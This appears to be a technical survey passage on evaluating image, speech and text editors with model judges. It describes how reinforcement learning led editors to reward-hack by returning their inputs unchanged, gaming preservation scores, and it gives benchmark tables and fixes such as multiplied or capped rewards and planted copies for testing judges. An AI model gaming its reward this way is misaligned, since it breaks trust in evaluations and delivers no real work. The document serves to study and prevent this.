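The simplest safeguard is to have a program, rather than a judge, decode the input and output and compare them pixel by pixel, sample by sample or letter by letter. Comparing the stored files is less reliable, since two files can hold the same picture with different dates or compression settings. If the contents are identical and the item needs a change, target success is 0 and preservation is perfect. This check would also have prevented EditPropBench's judge from reporting damage in an untouched manuscript. It would miss a copy with one altered pixel, so the judge still has to detect near-copies.

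For those, the judge needs the source beside the output and a warning that the two may match. *VINS-120K* (2026), a collection of training examples for image editors, includes such a warning in the prompt it uses to filter out bad examples. The judge must treat identical pictures as a failed edit and score the edit's success separately from unwanted changes.

In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models are better at describing the differences between two pictures than at scoring an edit. So they have one model write a report of every difference, however small. A second model then gives the scores, using the report, the pictures and the instruction. If the report lists no differences, a high score for execution is hard to justify.

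They used this procedure to label examples for training a small judge, FIRM-Edit-8B. The judge's execution scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed from people's by 0.53 points on average, compared with 0.72 for Qwen3-VL-235B, a far larger general model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of describing differences first, because the small judge also trained on 370,000 examples of the task.

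*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also has its judge compare the pictures side by side, but the judge writes two lists of findings instead of a score. Counting the entries is unreliable because one judge may describe a repainted sky in one line and another in five.

Human listeners need the same precautions. Fifteen people rated edited speech for *SEmoEdit* (2026), a method for changing the emotion in a voice. Some rival systems got higher ratings for naturalness or for keeping the speaker's voice, but their low editing scores suggest that they hardly changed the emotion. In the listening test for *dots.tts.edit* (2026), a speech editor, listeners hear the source first and then two anonymous outputs, and they judge instruction following separately. Each pair appears twice in each order. Model judges also need to see each pair in both orders. When Huang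 and colleagues swapped the order of two edits, the judge's preference reversed in up to 60.9% of cases, compared with 1.0% to 10.5% when they repeated the question without swapping them.

For properties such as duration, pitch or the number of boats, a measurement can replace the judge if it is accurate enough. In *DLEBench*, however, the object detector often missed small objects, so the judge also had to zoom in and search for them.

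### Planting unchanged outputs among the rated items

To measure how often a particular judge passes a copy, the benchmark builder can mix unchanged outputs with the real ones, process them all in the same way and hide which are which. The program that catches exact copies should skip the planted ones so that they reach the judge. The published results should state what share of the planted copies the judge passed.

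If none of *n* planted copies passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 6% for 50 copies and 1% for 300.

The builder should also plant correct edits, since a judge that fails everything will catch every copy. Suppose the judge passes 8% of the planted copies and 90% of the correct edits, and an editor's measured success is 12%. A rough estimate of its real success is

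(measured rate − copies passed) / (correct edits passed − copies passed) = (12 − 8) / (90 − 8) ≈ 5%

The estimate assumes that the judge passes the editor's failures as often as it passes copies. The judge may pass clumsy edits more or less often than copies.

Huang and colleagues made partial edits by taking finished edits and blending the edited region back towards the source at three strengths. They used these to test the models that checked whether their other alterations had left each edit intact. A benchmark could use the same series to test its judge and report how much of an edit has to disappear before the rating falls.

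### How a reward can teach copying

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the scores of its own outputs. In a common version, the system produces a group of outputs for each instruction, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the reward is the average of two scores from 0 to 1, execution (another name for target success) and preservation. The following numbers are invented, and the last column is a formula that Zhao and colleagues use, execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × preservation):

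| Output | Execution | Preservation | Weights 50:50 | Weights 60:40 | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged picture | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Slight edit | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| The editor's usual attempt | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Bolder attempt | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Skilled edit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

With equal weights, a slight edit scores 0.12 lower on execution than the usual attempt but 0.14 higher on preservation, so it gets more reward. The unchanged picture gets even more. A skilled edit would get far more than any of these, but this editor can't make one yet, so it has none to learn from. Copying is a local optimum because every small step away from it lowers the reward.

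Hard instructions make this worse. If every output in a group fails completely, execution is 0 for all of them and only preservation separates them, so training favours the output that changed least. An editor that succeeds in one of every 20 attempts on average has a 44% chance (0.95^16) of producing no success in a group of 16. If the reward multiplies execution by preservation, all 16 outputs get 0 and the group has no effect on training.

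### Editors that learned to copy

Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Qwen-Image-Edit with equal weights for execution and consistency, their name for preservation. The editor began to return pictures nearly identical to its inputs. They tested it on two benchmarks, GEdit-Bench, which scores out of 10, and ImgEdit, which scores out of 5:

| Training reward | GEdit-Bench: semantic consistency | GEdit-Bench: picture quality | GEdit-Bench: overall | ImgEdit: overall |
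|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Weights 50:50 | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 60% execution, 40% consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Multiplied | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The image editor that had almost stopped making edits had the highest picture quality. GEdit-Bench still detected the problem because it counts only the lower of its two consistency scores.

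A better judge would not have prevented the collapse. The rewards came from FIRM-Edit-8B, which had the lowest execution error of the eleven judges compared. Even a perfect judge would score an unchanged copy of the input 0 for execution and 1 for consistency, which the formula converts to half the maximum reward. Raising the weight on execution to 60% helped, but the editor was still worse than before training.

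The multiplied reward solved the problem in this experiment, but it still depends on the judge. If the judge gives an untouched picture 2 out of 5 for execution, or 0.25 on the training scale, the copy's reward is also 0.25, which is more than the editor's usual attempt earns in the invented example. The formula is also lenient towards damage, because an edit that makes the change but ruins everything else gets 0.6.

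The second case is advertising pictures, where an image-editing model has to put a product in a new setting without altering its label. In *ProductConsistency*, Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) tried rewarding the similarity between the product's embeddings before and after the edit. They isolated the product from each picture first, so a new background should not have lowered the reward. The model still learned to reproduce the input, perhaps because new lighting or a new angle also lowers the similarity.

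GPT-5.1 then rated the results out of 10 for product consistency, for the accuracy of the text on the product, and for aesthetics together with instruction following:

| Editor | Product consistency | Text | Aesthetics and instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.46 | 7.60 | 8.25 | 8.10 |
| Rewarded for product similarity | 9.09 | 9.21 | 5.39 | 7.90 |
| Rewarded for matching captions and text | 8.89 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.71 |

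When the editor learned to copy its input, its overall score fell by only 0.2 and stayed above those of five other editors in the comparison. Two of the three ratings improve when the output matches the input, and the third combines instruction following with appearance. A separate score for the requested change would have made the failure obvious.

The reward in the last row checks the lettering and compares a description of the original product with a model's caption of the edited picture. An exact copy should do very well on both, so this reward doesn't rule out copying either. It probably worked because a good edit also scores close to the maximum, so changing less would add little to the reward.

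Text systems can also drift toward copying their input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*SAGE*, 2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries, rewarding it for how highly the search engine then ranked the relevant documents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents, the original queries scored 0.663 and an untrained model's rewrites scored 0.637. Rewriting therefore risked lowering the score, and models trained with earlier methods settled on copying the query.

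| Training set-up | Search score | Queries rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows the query to stay unchanged | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same, with a penalty for exact copies | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt produced nearly all of the improvement. The penalty removed almost all the remaining copies without improving the search, probably because some queries were already as good as they could be. An unchanged output is sometimes the best answer in this task, but a fixed penalty lowers its reward every time.

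### Rewards that stop paying for sameness

Another fix is to cap the reward for similarity. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite sentences to make them harder to translate. In an early version, the reward rose as a rewrite's similarity to the original approached 1. The later version gives +0.5 to any rewrite with a similarity of at least 0.70 and −0.5 to the rest. A copy still gets +0.5, but so does a rewrite that changes a lot and stays above the threshold, so the similarity reward no longer favours copying.

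*AuK Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that generates speech in a given person's voice, compares voices only among outputs that have all the words right. An output with wrong words therefore can't make up for them by sounding like the speaker. Training for an image editor could likewise compare how well outputs preserve the rest of the image only among those that made the requested change. If none did, preservation would have no influence.

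Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-GRPO*, divide the picture instead. Software marks the region that the instruction concerns, and the preservation reward covers only what lies outside it. They trained FLUX.1-Kontext with several combinations of rewards and measured the share of pixels outside the region that stayed practically the same:

| Training | Pixels unchanged outside the region | GEdit-Bench overall |
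|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 57.6% | 6.04 |
| Preservation reward only | 64.1% | 5.09 |
| Editing reward only | 52.5% | 6.44 |
| Both, added into one reward | 57.9% | 6.15 |
| Both, each applied to its own region | 60.3% | 6.34 |

Rewarding preservation alone made the editor more conservative, even though the reward ignored the region the editor was supposed to change. But a score of 5.09 is far above the 1.06 of the editor that had learned to copy, and Xu and colleagues report no collapse into copying. Even the added reward brought a small improvement on both measures. The difference from the 50:50 reward may come from leaving the edited region out of the preservation score, since in principle a successful edit then shouldn't lower that score. The base model, the weights and the training method also differed, so the comparison can't show whether this is the cause.

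Reward training can also lead video generators to produce static clips. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) cites a report that this happened to LongCat-Video, whose developers countered it by combining several rewards. The paper's own remedy is to train the reward model on clips with suppressed motion and clips with invented motion, both labelled as bad examples.
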